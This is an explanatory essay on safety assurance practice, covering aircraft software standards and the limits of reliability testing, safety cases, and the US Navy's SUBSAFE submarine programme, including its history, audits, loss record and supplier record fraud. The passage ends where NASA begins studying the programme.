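# Safety practices from nuclear submarines and government software assurance: what works, what becomes paperwork, and what transfers to AI

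## What safety assurance is, and what it would mean for a standard to work

Safety assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries whose machines can kill many people at once, such as aviation, nuclear power and defence, employ specialists to do this work, and a regulator or another official usually has to accept the result before the machine goes into service. Some of these industries have excellent safety records. Many people now propose that AI developers copy their well-known practices, such as the US Navy's submarine safety programme and the rules for aircraft software.

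Safety assurance is the work of giving people a reason to believe that a system is safe. Fitting a second brake to a lift makes the lift safer, but people outside the workshop have more reason to believe this if someone tests the brake and records the result. Much assurance work follows standards, which are documents that list what developers must do or show. Copying a standard from another field makes sense only if the standard helped to produce that field's good safety record, which is hard to establish.

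### From an altitude hold to a safety case

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) breaks the usual process for a critical system into eight steps. An autopilot's altitude hold, which keeps an aircraft at a chosen height, is a convenient example.

1. Engineers describe the environment: the aeroplane and its aerodynamics, the weather, the pilots, and the sensors, including how often each sensor fails and in what way.
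2. They write the system requirements, which concern effects on the world. In altitude-hold mode the aircraft must stay within some range of the chosen height. How the autopilot manages this is left for later.
3. They carry out a hazard analysis, a systematic search for circumstances in which the system in its surroundings could cause harm. One hazard here is that the nose pitches down when nobody commanded it, perhaps because a faulty sensor reads too high.
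4. They write safety requirements, which set limits on how often the hazard may occur and demand layers of defence. In civil aircraft, no single fault may lead to catastrophe.
5. They validate the requirements, checking that these deal with every hazard on the list. Fixes create hazards of their own (add a second altitude sensor, and someone has to decide what the autopilot does when the two disagree), so the team goes round steps 3 to 5 until the list stops growing.
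6. They write the specification, which describes how the system will work: which sensors it reads, how it combines them, how far it moves the control surfaces.
7. They verify the specification and the finished software against the safety requirements, mostly through code review, automated analysis of the code and testing.
8. They assemble a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. An official reads it and decides whether the aircraft may fly.

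Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, distinguishes validation, which answers the question "are we building the right system?", from verification, which answers "are we building the system right?" Software can do exactly what its specification says and still crash an aircraft if the specification is wrong. The distinction also explains why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but never software on its own. Hazards lie in the world around the software, so nobody can list them without knowing which aeroplane it will fly in.

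### Evidence about the work and evidence about the product

A safety case needs evidence, and McCardel, Holloway and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance* that something can be evidence only for a particular claim. A rock on the floor beside a broken window supports the claim that a rock broke the window, but only for someone who also believes that the rock was not there beforehand. In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), the National Research Council makes the related argument that developers must state exactly what they claim for a system, since no system is dependable in every respect.

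Process evidence, such as the signed minutes of a requirements review, shows that people followed the prescribed steps. Product evidence concerns how the finished system behaves, and includes test results, faults found in the code, and service history. One document can be both. A test log is process evidence for the claim that the team ran the required tests, and product evidence for the claim that an autopilot holds its altitude in turbulence.

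Process evidence supports a conclusion about safety only if we assume that teams who follow the process end up with fewer dangerous faults. Official standards rely heavily on this assumption. *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a NASA paper by Graydon and Holloway on how one might find out whether software standards work, examines DO-178C, the guidelines that aviation regulators accept for aircraft software. None of DO-178C's requirements directly measures what the software contributes to safety, or even whether the software is correct. Each concerns something an assessor can check, such as whether developers reviewed the requirements or whether their tests exercised enough of the code. Rushby's *Can Certification Be Made More Scientific?* (2006) bluntly summarizes the reasoning as "we'll show how hard we've tried", since we cannot demonstrate how well we've done.

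### Why regulators rely on process

For a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, aviation guidance calls for a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Rushby's 2006 slides show how such a figure could be derived. In the example, a fleet flies ten million hours over its lifetime and should not lose one aircraft. Each aircraft has ten subsystems, each with ten possible catastrophic failures. Dividing one loss per ten million hours among those hundred possible failures gives each a maximum rate of one per billion hours.

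Now suppose a developer wants to demonstrate that figure by running the system and watching. If the system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, then:

chance of no failure in n hours = e^(−λn)

e^(−λn) = 0.05 when λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After n hours without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n per hour, because a higher rate would produce a failure-free run that long less than 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion per hour would therefore take three billion hours, which is about 340,000 years for one copy or 340 years for a thousand copies running continuously.

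The same figure of three billion hours appears in an annex to IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the figure in order to criticize it, arguing that software often breaks the assumptions behind the calculation. The calculation assumes that the chance of failure, the software version, the hardware and the pattern of use all stay the same throughout, that any failure would be noticed, and that none occurs. A developer who fixes a failure has to start counting hours again from zero.

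Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without failing, then fail on 29 February 2020. Those four years of operation would give no sign of the fault. Running a million copies for one hour each is also no substitute for running one copy for a million hours, because some faults build up over time.

Other researchers reached the same practical conclusion much earlier. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, found that the usual statistical methods would require impractical amounts of testing, and that more elaborate models did not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that developers of the most critical software do not usually demonstrate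 rigorously that it meets its target. Rushby's slides put the practical limit of statistical testing at about one failure in ten thousand, five orders of magnitude short of the target. Even real service does not provide enough evidence. By Rushby's 2017 count, the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights. A perfect record over all of them, on one unchanged version of the software, would put the bound at about one failure in 20 million flights.

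So approval has to rest on something besides watching the machine run. Rushby's 2017 lectures contain an ingenious account of how process evidence could fill the gap. Let p be the probability that the system has no dangerous faults at all, and q the chance that a faulty system fails on any one flight. Then:

chance of surviving n flights = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n

The second term shrinks as the number of flights grows, but the first stays constant. If careful development justifies 90% confidence that the system is free of dangerous faults, the chance of a lifetime without a dangerous failure is at least 90%, however long the lifetime. That is still too low for a regulator who approves ten aircraft types and can expect one of them to be faulty. But the regulator doesn't need confidence in the whole lifetime on the first day. Flight tests and good process need only justify confidence in the first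 six months of a small fleet. Six months without a dangerous failure then support confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet, and engineers repair faults as they find them.

Under this model, trusting process can be rational, depending on the value of p. The 90% figure is a judgement that isn't based on any public measurements.

### Four things "works" could mean

Graydon and Holloway's title refers to this missing measurement. A regulator who accepts software because it conforms to a standard, without knowing whether the standard works, is running an experiment on the public. If nobody collects the right data, the experiment is unplanned and will probably never show whether the standard does work. In 2014 the two organised a workshop to plan the experiment. The participants found they first had to define "works", and they proposed four kinds of definition.

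A standard might work by bounding uncertainty. Each requirement filters out some faults, different requirements catch different ones, and the faults that get through all of them are rare enough to accept. Most people have this meaning in mind when they say a standard works, and it bears most directly on whether to let an aircraft fly. Graydon and Holloway think too little is known to say whether any standard works in this sense.

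A more modest goal is for the standard to prevent particular mistakes, ideally the ones that caused past accidents. Researchers could test this by counting those mistakes before and after a new rule takes effect. The weakness of this approach is that such rules can stop applying when the technology changes. A rule against most backward jumps may have prevented errors when programmers wrote in assembly language, but it makes no sense in most of the languages that replaced it.

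Alternatively, a standard may work through its effect on people. Developers may learn good habits from reading it, and the difficulty of complying may keep incompetent firms out of the business. Several participants believed that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without standards. If they are right, a firm that copies the documents but lacks the skilled people gains little.

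Finally, a standard might work because it gives certifiers leverage. An assessor who can withhold approval can insist on a safer design before granting it. The text of the standard could then be vague and incomplete and still do its job, provided that the assessor can recognise an unsafe system and refuse it. If so, a new industry that adopted the same text as a voluntary code would lose much of the benefit, because no assessor could withhold approval.

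The difference between correctness and safety applies to all four. DO-178C addresses whether software meets its requirements, and it leaves the safety analysis that produces those requirements to other documents. The standard could therefore fully achieve its purpose while the aircraft remained dangerous.

### What a good safety record can prove

Graydon and Holloway conclude that there is "little compelling evidence of the overall efficacy" of software safety standards. The obvious counterargument is aviation's safety record. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, an essay on the previous edition of the aircraft software guidelines, Daniels (2014) counted over 22,000 certified jets in service and found no hull loss in passenger service that anyone had ascribed to software failure. Daniels called this result comforting and surprising, but also had concerns about it.

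Other factors could have produced the same record. Careful firms may both comply with standards and build safe software, in which case their care could explain the safety entirely. In many applications, disasters are so rare that the count could be the same for decades under a useless standard as under a superb one. The standards also changed over the years, and by some accounts certain assessors are lenient, so "complied with the standard" can mean different things. The data that could help separate these explanations, mainly defect logs and incident reports, belong to companies with commercial and legal reasons to keep them private. Daniels gives pilots as another possible explanation. When a faulty sensor unit upset a Boeing 777 in flight, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally, so the software's record stayed clean.

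The standards may still be useful. Daniels worries that if nobody knows which parts matter, someone trying to cut costs may drop one that does. The essay proposes a feasible experiment: two teams would verify existing open-source software to different levels of the aircraft guidelines, then count the defects they found at each level relative to the effort it took.

Later work has not changed this conclusion. In *Safety Cases* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins looked for proof that safety cases improve safety and found little. The main study of their effectiveness, from 2017, relied on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners reported their own experience. The three are safety-case researchers themselves, which makes their finding more credible. They would rather know whether, and where, safety cases work better than the alternatives. They think "do safety cases work?"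 is the wrong question because hardly any safety activity has been shown to work.

The most suggestive evidence comes from the accident record. Bloomfield and Rushby report that all accidents of modern aircraft, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, have come from failures to validate the requirements (step 5), and none from a failure of verification (step 7). General carefulness can't easily explain this difference, since the same industry does both jobs. The pattern suggests that verification as the industry practises it is good enough, but it could also mean that verification is the easier job. It also doesn't show which of the many required activities are worth doing.

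### A test for compliance theatre

People in many industries complain of compliance theatre, meaning activity that satisfies an assessor without making the system safer or revealing that it is unsafe. Used loosely, the phrase is just an insult for paperwork people dislike. *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) provides a way to test the complaint. It examines safety activities that preceded well-known accidents, looking for "probative blindness", where an activity gave people confidence out of proportion to what it could tell them about real problems.

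Two questions follow from their work. Could the activity ever have returned "no"? And when it did, did anyone act?

The Boeing 787's batteries failed on the first count. The manufacturer put every battery through a CT scanner to look for debris and for wrinkles in the cell windings. After two batteries failed in service in January 2013, one of them in flight, investigators discovered that the scanner's resolution was too low to show either defect. The inspection rejected some batteries, though less than one percent, so it could easily have looked serious to an auditor. The safety assessment had estimated that a cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours, but both incidents came within the first 52,000 flight hours.

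Before the Deepwater Horizon blowout of April 2010, the rig's crew lowered the pressure in the drill pipe to test whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding. The pressure rose again each time, which meant that it wasn't. The crew attributed the reading to a "bladder effect", ran a different version of the test, and counted that as a pass although the drill pipe was still at high pressure. Rae and Alexander distinguish such cases from those in which people recognise the danger but still fail to respond effectively, which they label "neither blind nor safe". The safety activity protects nobody in either case, but the remedies differ because a better test helps only people who are prepared to believe its result.

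The two questions need to be applied with care. Some activities, such as fitting a backup system, make a machine safer directly, so they aren't theatre just because they cannot return a "no". A long run of passes doesn't show whether a test works, since a sound product should pass. And after an accident, almost any test looks as though it should have caught the problem. It is better to check a test beforehand by planting a known defect and seeing whether anyone finds it. Researchers already do this to measure how well people inspect source code. Sending one battery with a deliberately wrinkled winding through the scanner with the rest would have quickly shown that the 787 inspection missed such defects.

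## The US Navy's submarine safety programme

SUBSAFE is the US Navy's programme for keeping seawater out of its submarines and getting them back to the surface if water comes in. The Navy created it in 1963, after a submarine sank with everyone aboard, and has never lost a submarine that held a SUBSAFE certificate. It is hard to work out how much of that record is due to the programme. NASA and the Navy's own software engineers later borrowed from SUBSAFE.

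### The loss of Thresher

USS Thresher was the first of a new class of fast, quiet, deep-diving nuclear submarines. On 10 April 1963 it sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern coast of the United States, killing 112 naval personnel and 17 civilians.

In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), Sullivan, then in charge of the programme's technical requirements, gave Congress the Navy's reconstruction of the Thresher accident. The submarine had about 3,000 pipe joints that had to withstand full sea pressure, each sealed with a silver alloy by brazing, a process similar to soldering. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of these joints, on condition that the testing didn't delay the ship. Fourteen percent, or about twenty, were sub-standard. At that rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 would have been sub-standard.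 The sample is small, so if inspectors chose the joints at random, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 270 to 610. Although the test had exposed weak joints, the submarine still went to sea with about 2,850 joints that nobody had tested this way.

The Navy believes that at least one joint burst and flooded the engine room, where the crew could not reach the equipment needed to stop the water. Salt spray shorted electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew then tried to surface by blowing the main ballast tanks, which means forcing the water out with compressed air. Moisture in the air system probably froze and blocked the pipes, and the boat took on water faster than the tanks could empty.

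Some acoustic experts dispute this account, according to *H-019-3* (Cox, 2018), a list of American submarine accidents by the director of the Navy's history office. They argue that any leak at that depth would have made a tremendous noise, and recordings of the sinking contain no such sound. Something other than flooding may therefore have shut down the reactor.

Without waiting to settle the question, the Navy restricted how deep all its submarines could dive. A court of inquiry produced 166 findings of fact and 19 recommendations. SUBSAFE began in June 1963, less than two months after the sinking, and its certification rules followed on 20 December. The Navy changed those rules 37 times over the next 11 years, then collected them in a manual in 1974. Much of the programme would make sense even if the acoustic experts are right, because the rules covered recovery as well as flooding, and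 on either account Thresher lost power at depth and could not return to the surface.

### How a pipe joint gets its certificate

The programme aims only to provide "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull will stay watertight and that the crew can recover from a flood. McKnight (2019), in *Former COMNAVSEA Sullivan Packs House at Carderock for Lecture on Submarine Safety*, quotes Sullivan's summary: "Flooding and flooding recovery; that's it." Other Navy organisations deal with fires, weapons and the reactor.

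For each class of submarine, engineers draw a boundary around the structures, systems and components that matter for this purpose, and record it in a set of "boundary books". Everything inside the boundary gets special treatment. A NASA team (2002) spent several months studying how this works in practice, and its report and Sullivan's testimony give enough detail to follow a single part through the system. Suppose a shipyard has to replace a joint in a seawater pipe on a submarine already in service.

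The joint is inside the boundary, so the Navy's technical requirements apply. They cover the material, the method of making the joint and the inspections it must pass. For parts like this, the Navy prescribes both what the part must do and how the shipyard must make it, because its methods draw on lessons from many earlier submarines.

Next the yard needs the right metal, so the purchase contract states the requirements and inspectors check the metal when it arrives. For the most critical materials, Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine may run a full chemical analysis. Staff mark the metal and control how they store and handle it. Before installing it, they can check the marking against a Navy database. If the wrong metal still ends up in the submarine, the organisation that installed it is responsible.

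Because the submarine already has a certificate, the repair also falls under "re-entry control", the procedure for disturbing anything inside the boundary. Someone must authorise the job in advance. The people who do the work and test it must sign, and an independent reviewer checks that the paperwork is complete before anyone closes the job.

These steps produce a form for the joint, the results of its non-destructive tests (ultrasound, for example) and the results of a pressure test with water. The Navy calls such records objective quality evidence. NASA's report defines this as any statement of fact about the quality of a product or service that is based on observations, measurements or tests that others can verify. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy cannot certify work without this evidence, however skilled the worker and however good the result.

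Some of this is product evidence, such as the ultrasonic reading, and some is process evidence, such as the signature of a worker who followed the procedure. Pipe joints are unusually well suited to this kind of checking because an instrument can measure their quality before the submarine dives, and the Navy knows from long experience how good a joint needs to be.

After a long overhaul, auditors from headquarters examine a sample of the work. They also pick at least three critical components and trace each one in depth. The shipyard has to resolve the most important discrepancies before the crew holds a full rehearsal at the pier. The programme manager then presents the evidence to a senior official, who can approve sea trials. The submarine may operate without restriction only after a second review, held after the trials.

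The Navy keeps the joint's records for the submarine's whole life, and maintenance cards specify when and how to reinspect critical items and what result is acceptable. If the crew or shipyard misses an inspection, the Navy can forbid the submarine to dive. A submarine that loses its certificate may not submerge until it is recertified, according to *Naval sea systems command submarine safety (SUBSAFE) program* (Sullivan, Iwanowicz and colleagues, 2005). This gives the paperwork real force, because a submarine can do little of its work on the surface.

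### Who can stop a submarine

Three parties have to agree before a submarine gets its certificate. The programme manager runs the project, including its cost and schedule. The technical authority, a group of engineers with formal warrants for their specialities, sets the requirements and decides whether to allow any departure from them. The safety and quality assurance office audits the work. Each can halt certification until its concern is resolved. *The US Navy's Submarine Safety Standards* (Schaffer, 2015), a presentation by the safety office's deputy director, calls this arrangement "separation of powers".

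A manager who is late and over budget is tempted to believe that a doubtful joint is probably fine. SUBSAFE protects against this by letting managers ask the technical authority for a waiver but not grant one themselves. NASA's team, which summed up the programme's resistance to budget pressure as "no certification, no submarine", found that this arrangement made safety requirements almost entirely non-negotiable.

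In 2002 the safety office was only partly separate from the managers building new submarines. The office reported to the deputy commander for submarines and the managers reported to the programme executive officer, but the same admiral held both jobs. The technical authority sat outside that admiral's organisation, so at least one check remained independent of it. The Navy had also delegated some decisions about non-conforming work to the shipyards and their government supervisors, within set limits, to save effort as its staff shrank. The right to stop certification therefore probably matters more than formal reporting lines.

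The Navy created the independent safety office in September 1985, 22 years after SUBSAFE began. It had lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarine in those 22 years. Audits date back to 1963, but the three-way arrangement that outsiders now admire cannot explain the whole safety record.

The nuclear reactors on the same submarines come under a separate organisation, Naval Reactors, which Admiral Hyman Rickover founded and ran for 34 years. It organises safety quite differently. According to NASA's report, Naval Reactors tries to make safety part of everyone's job instead of giving it to a separate group, and its project officers and technical directors are both responsible for it. It relies on careful selection, long training and a rule that staff must report problems and minority opinions to the top. Bowman (2003), in *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman*, credits this culture with 55 years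 of success. If both organisations deserve their reputations, separation of powers is only one way to run a safe programme. Both organisations have technical experts who can delay work.

### Audits, trouble reports and training

SUBSAFE has two kinds of audit. A certification audit examines one submarine, checking its records and a sample of its equipment. A functional audit examines an organisation, partly by watching people do their jobs, to see whether its procedures and habits are likely to produce sound work. According to Schaffer, each firm authorised to work on submarines gets a functional audit every two years and stays on the Navy's list only if the results are satisfactory. The Navy also audits its own headquarters. Each organisation audits itself before the auditors arrive so it can compare its findings with theirs, and a large difference would itself be a warning.

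Between audits, the programme depends on people reporting their own mistakes. Portsmouth holds a meeting called a critique within a day or two of a significant problem. The workers involved explain what happened, and the group keeps asking "why?" until it reaches a cause. The yard held about 140 of these a year for non-nuclear work. If a problem could affect another shipyard, Portsmouth had to send a preliminary trouble report within 24 hours and a final one, with causes and remedies, within ten days.

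An agreement with the union prevents managers from using the results of a critique to discipline a worker. The Navy doesn't punish honest mistakes, but it may punish people who hide them. This is sensible because the person who made a bad joint is often the only one who knows about it, and will keep quiet if speaking up is riskier.

Everyone in the programme, from new workers to three-star admirals, takes yearly training and has to pass an exam. Staff at headquarters watch a video about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, while the trainer reminds them that people were dying as it happened. Sullivan explained in the 2019 lecture that they do this because success makes people complacent, and after a couple of generations the people in charge no longer remember the disaster.

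The programme had already lapsed once, in the mid-1980s. Audits turned up discrepancies inside the SUBSAFE boundary and several SUBSAFE components failed or caused problems, so the Navy's chief engineer ordered a review. The reviewers found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat the standards as goals instead of firm requirements. No certified submarine sank during this lapse, so the loss record would have looked perfect whether or not the programme was healthy.

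### How good is the record?

Sullivan testified that the Navy lost sixteen submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard and did not have a SUBSAFE certificate.

Sullivan also said that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss of Scorpion, but the investigations did not establish this. Cox reports that the court of inquiry listed a torpedo accident first among the possible causes, but that neither the court nor the engineers who later studied photographs of the wreck reached a firm conclusion.

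Counting the losses takes some judgement because some submarines sank before the Navy had commissioned them or after it had retired them, and others sank but returned to service. Sullivan doesn't list the sixteen. The table below uses Cox's dates and descriptions, and covers submarines in service that sank or ran aground and were wrecked, excluding the years when the United States was fighting in the Second World War.

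| Date | Submarine | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1915 | F-4 | Battery acid leak led to a breach in the hull | 21 |
| December 1917 | F-1 | Collision with another submarine | 19 |
| March 1920 | H-1 | Ran aground, then sank under tow | 4 |
| September 1920 | S-5 | Flooded through the air intake | 0 |
| October 1923 | O-5 | Collision with a steamer | 3 |
| September 1925 | S-51 | Collision with a steamer | 33 |
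| December 1927 | S-4 | Collision with a Coast Guard ship | 40 |
| May 1939 | Squalus | Air intake valve failed on a test dive | 26 |
| June 1941 | O-9 | Sank on a deep test dive | 33 |
| August 1949 | Cochino | Electrical fire and battery explosions | 7 |
| May 1958 | Stickleback | Lost power, then collided with a warship | 0 |
| April 1963 | Thresher | Probably flooding, then loss of power | 129 |
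| May 1968 | Scorpion | Unknown | 99 |

(Cox dates the loss of Stickleback to 1959, but the usual date is 1958. Six of Cochino's seven dead came from the submarine that rescued her crew.) That makes twelve losses before SUBSAFE, or eighteen with the six wartime losses that Cox attributes to accident or grounding. Sullivan's figure of sixteen falls between these counts, so it is reasonable.

Applying the rate of loss before June 1963 to the years since gives an estimate of how many losses SUBSAFE might have prevented. *Recognizing SUBSAFE Excellence* (Scott, 2022), a Navy article from December 2022, reports no later disaster on this scale, so the calculation below covers the 59.5 years up to that month.

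| Earlier period used for comparison | Losses | Years | Losses expected, 1963–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1915–1963, Sullivan's count | 16 | 48 | 20 |
| 1915–1963, excluding the Second World War | 12 | 44.3 | 16 |
| September 1945–April 1963 | 3 | 17.6 | 10 |
| The same postwar years, without Thresher | 2 | 17.6 | 7 |

The Navy actually lost one submarine. Sullivan's baseline suggests that it avoided 19 losses, while a postwar baseline suggests nine. The postwar baseline is fairer because a submarine of 1920 had little in common with one of 1960, and submarines were already getting safer before SUBSAFE existed.

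There is also a case for leaving Thresher out of the earlier rate. The Navy started SUBSAFE because Thresher sank, so any "before" period that runs up to the programme's start is bound to end with a disaster, which makes the earlier rate look worse than it was. Similarly, a road junction that gets a speed camera after a bad crash will usually have fewer crashes the next year, even if the camera has no effect.

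With so few losses, chance matters as well. Suppose the rate of loss never changed after 1945. The 17.6 years before SUBSAFE make up 23% of the period from 1945 to 2022, so each loss had a 0.23 chance of falling in them. In fact, three of the four losses did. The chance of at least three doing so is:

4 × 0.23³ × 0.77 + 0.23⁴ ≈ 0.04

That would be fairly strong evidence of a real improvement. Without Thresher, two of the three remaining losses came before SUBSAFE, and the chance of at least two is:

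3 × 0.23² × 0.77 + 0.23³ ≈ 0.13

That is much weaker. These sums also weight every year equally, although the number of submarines and their time at sea varied. A better comparison would divide losses by the total years of operation across all submarines.

Something besides SUBSAFE must have helped reduce losses, because accidents mostly outside its scope also became rarer. Of the twelve earlier losses in the table, only five (F-4, S-5, Squalus, O-9 and Thresher) look like the kind of accident SUBSAFE exists to prevent. The other seven were collisions, a grounding and a fire. At the old peacetime rate, the Navy would have lost about nine more submarines in these other ways between 1963 and 2022. It lost at most one, Scorpion, which a torpedo accident may have sunk.

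The comparison is imperfect because a sound hull and a good ballast system can also save a submarine after a collision. In January 2005 USS San Francisco hit an underwater mountain at high speed. One sailor died and the bow was badly damaged, but the submarine surfaced. SUBSAFE's rules on recovery might well save a submarine in this sort of accident, though Cox doesn't say that they saved San Francisco.

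Several other changes could explain the improvement. Nuclear submarines depend much less on batteries, which contributed to the loss of F-4 and Cochino, and they spend less time on the surface among other ships. Their reactor operators train for over a year before they qualify. Each new class starts from the specification of the last one and adds what the Navy has learned since, including lessons from SUBSAFE, so it is hard to separate the effects of better design from those of better assurance.

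Nuclear power can't be the whole explanation, because Cox's list includes five Soviet or Russian nuclear submarines that sank in service after 1968: K-8, K-429, K-219, K-278 and Kursk. But four of the five losses involved fires or explosions, which SUBSAFE doesn't cover, so the contrast between the two navies is stronger evidence about everything else the Americans were doing than about SUBSAFE.

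SUBSAFE very probably made American submarines safer. The strongest reason to think so is that the programme made it much harder for a shipyard to let a submarine sail with known defects, as Thresher's did after finding that one joint in seven was bad. The sinkings alone can't show how large the effect was. Comparing the share of joints that fail inspection today with the 14% on Thresher would be more informative than another decade without a loss.

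### What it costs

The Navy and its contractors share the programme's costs, which include audits, record-keeping, yearly training, extra inspections and the price of metal with a documented history. Delay is also expensive. *Some Navy subs are waiting years for shipyard work* (Williams, 2026) reports that attack submarines spent 41 ship-years idle over the past decade, and *15,000 operational days lost due to US submarine maintenance delays, GAO finds* (Peck, 2026) puts the cost of supporting the idle boats and their crews at $3.4 billion. Both figures come from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. They cover maintenance delays in general, so they don't measure the cost of SUBSAFE, but they show what the Navy can lose when an inspection keeps a submarine in the yard.

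The Navy has tried to reduce the burden of its safety rules without weakening them. NASA's team found that maintenance planners were using decades of reliability data to replace some "ultraconservative" requirements from the late 1960s. While designing its Virginia-class submarines, the Navy also asked contractors to look for cheaper ways to meet the same safety requirements.

### When the records were wrong

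A safety system that relies on records is vulnerable to bad records. Schaffer's presentation describes three cases in which unsuitable or undocumented material got into critical parts of submarines.

The first problem began with a 1987 military specification that told suppliers to buy commercial-grade pipe meeting an industry standard and then carry out some additional tests. At the time the two documents closely matched. Over the years the industry body made some of its tests optional and dropped others, and pipe distributors assumed they could stop doing them, although the military specification still required them. The Navy's receiving inspectors made the same mistake, so they accepted shipment after shipment, and shipyards installed the pipe. The Navy then had to decide whether the pipe was good enough to stay in each place it had been used. Schaffer doesn't say how or when anyone noticed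 the problem, only that it developed "over the years".

This failure happened even though nobody lied or skipped the inspection. The supplier and the inspector were supposed to be independent checks, but both misread the same document in the same way. A third inspector with the same understanding would have missed the problem too.

The second case concerned an alloy of nickel, copper and aluminium that gets most of its strength from the aluminium. Some aluminium burns off when melting begins, so a major supplier used to add a little extra at that point. The supplier stopped doing this to save money, because the affected end of each ingot was going to be cut off anyway. Without the extra aluminium, workers needed to cut off more of the ingot, but nobody retrained the operator, who went on trimming just enough to make the end square.

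Chemical testing should have detected the weak metal, but the supplier took its samples too far from the end. The original manufacturer's heat treatment then hid the problem by getting as much strength as possible from whatever aluminium was left. The weakness appeared later, when companies making fasteners and other products used the minimum permitted heat treatment and the metal fell short of its required strength. Schaffer gives no dates for this case either. The sampling could reject bad metal in general but could not detect this defect, the same flaw as in the battery scans on the Boeing 787.

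Records can also be forged. Bristol Alloys, a distributor, altered genuine material records to show different sizes or lengths, so that old evidence appeared to cover new orders. Someone checking whether a part was fit to install asked for the same record from both Bristol and the mill that had made the metal, and the two versions didn't match. Investigators then found widespread falsification. The owner went to jail, and the government barred the company from contracts. When the shipbuilder physically inspected material that Bristol had already supplied, it found many substitutions. Schaffer doesn't say how long the fraud had lasted. An auditor could have read Bristol's file without finding anything wrong, because exposing the fraud required a second copy from a source that Bristol didn't control.

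The fraud at the Bradken foundry in Tacoma, Washington, lasted much longer. Bradken was the Navy's leading supplier of high-strength steel castings for submarines, and shipbuilders used its castings to make hulls. The foundry's director of metallurgy falsified the results of strength and toughness tests from 1985 to 2017, according to Fox News' *Metallurgist Elaine Thomas pleads guilty to fraud after falsifying steel-test results*, which cites her plea agreement. The false results covered more than 240 batches of steel, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy.

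The fraud came to light after a colleague in the laboratory noticed in May 2017 that someone had altered test cards, according to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020). Bradken told the Navy about the discrepancies but misleadingly suggested that they weren't the result of fraud, which delayed the Navy's investigation. The company paid $10.9 million in 2020 to settle the civil case. The metallurgist pleaded guilty in 2021 and was sentenced to 30 months in prison in February 2022. By then the Navy had spent nearly $14 million, including the cost of 50,000 hours of engineering work, assessing the risk to 30 submarines, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). Some of the substandard parts are still in service under extra monitoring.

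The fraud began in the same year that the Navy created its independent safety office, and it continued through three decades of audits. This may be partly because suppliers of new material are exempt from the Navy's functional audit requirement. Schaffer says that the rules require these audits every two years for firms that repair and maintain submarines, while the Navy relies on its purchasing process to oversee suppliers of new material. Shipbuilders do audit their critical suppliers, but an audit that compares a test record with the requirement will miss a carefully forged record. Retesting a few finished castings in a laboratory independent of the foundry would have been much more likely to expose the fraud. Half the orders were affected, so even a small random sample would probably have included some bad steel.

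The Bradken case also makes the safety record harder to interpret. For decades, submarines went to sea with steel that hadn't passed its tests, and none of them sank, so the Navy's requirements may include a generous margin. But the tests were meant to show that the steel would hold in a collision or in combat, and few submarines have been in either.

Coworkers also exposed the most recent case, at Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia, one of the two companies that build the Navy's submarines. In September 2024 the company disclosed that some of its welders had knowingly broken the rules. The Navy Secretary told Congress in a letter on 3 October that 26 ships were affected (Stars and Stripes, 2024). Three were already in service, including two new submarines. The faulty welds were on non-critical components, and the Navy's technical authority judged all three ships safe to operate (Air Force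 Times, 2024).

The company learned of the faulty welds at its Newport News shipyard when workers reported themselves or called its hotline, according to *Navy Says 26 Ships Affected by Faulty Welds at Newport News Shipyard* (2024). The Navy Secretary heard about the welds on 24 September, but the shipyard's president didn't say when the first workers had come forward or how long the company took to tell the Navy. Fabey reported in *Shipbuilders, US Navy to assess amount of rework needed* that investigators later found about two dozen of the yard's 1,700 welders had skipped a preheating step. The Secretary mentioned a Justice Department inquiry into possible false claims and breaches of contract.

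The yard had already had a similar problem in 2009. One of its inspectors admitted falsifying inspection reports, and other inspectors had to review welds on nine submarines and four aircraft carriers, according to gCaptain. Falsified inspections are harder to contain than a welder's shortcut because they cast doubt on every weld the inspector approved.

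## Attempts to copy the submarine programme: NASA, fly-by-wire steering and naval cybersecurity

Three attempts to copy SUBSAFE help show which parts of it work beyond steel and pipework. NASA studied it as a model for human spaceflight. The Navy applied the same pattern to the computers that steer its newer submarines, and later to cybersecurity.

### NASA studies the Navy

In July 2002 NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, wrote to the Navy Secretary because he saw many similarities between human spaceflight and submarine operations, according to SpaceNews' *NASA and the U.S. Navy signed a Memorandum of Agreement*. The NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange began the next month. NASA's team watched Navy auditors at work in Groton, Connecticut, where Electric Boat builds submarines, and visited the repair yard at Portsmouth. NASA issued a first report that December (NASA, 2002) and a second, mostly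 about Naval Reactors, the following July (NASA, 2003).

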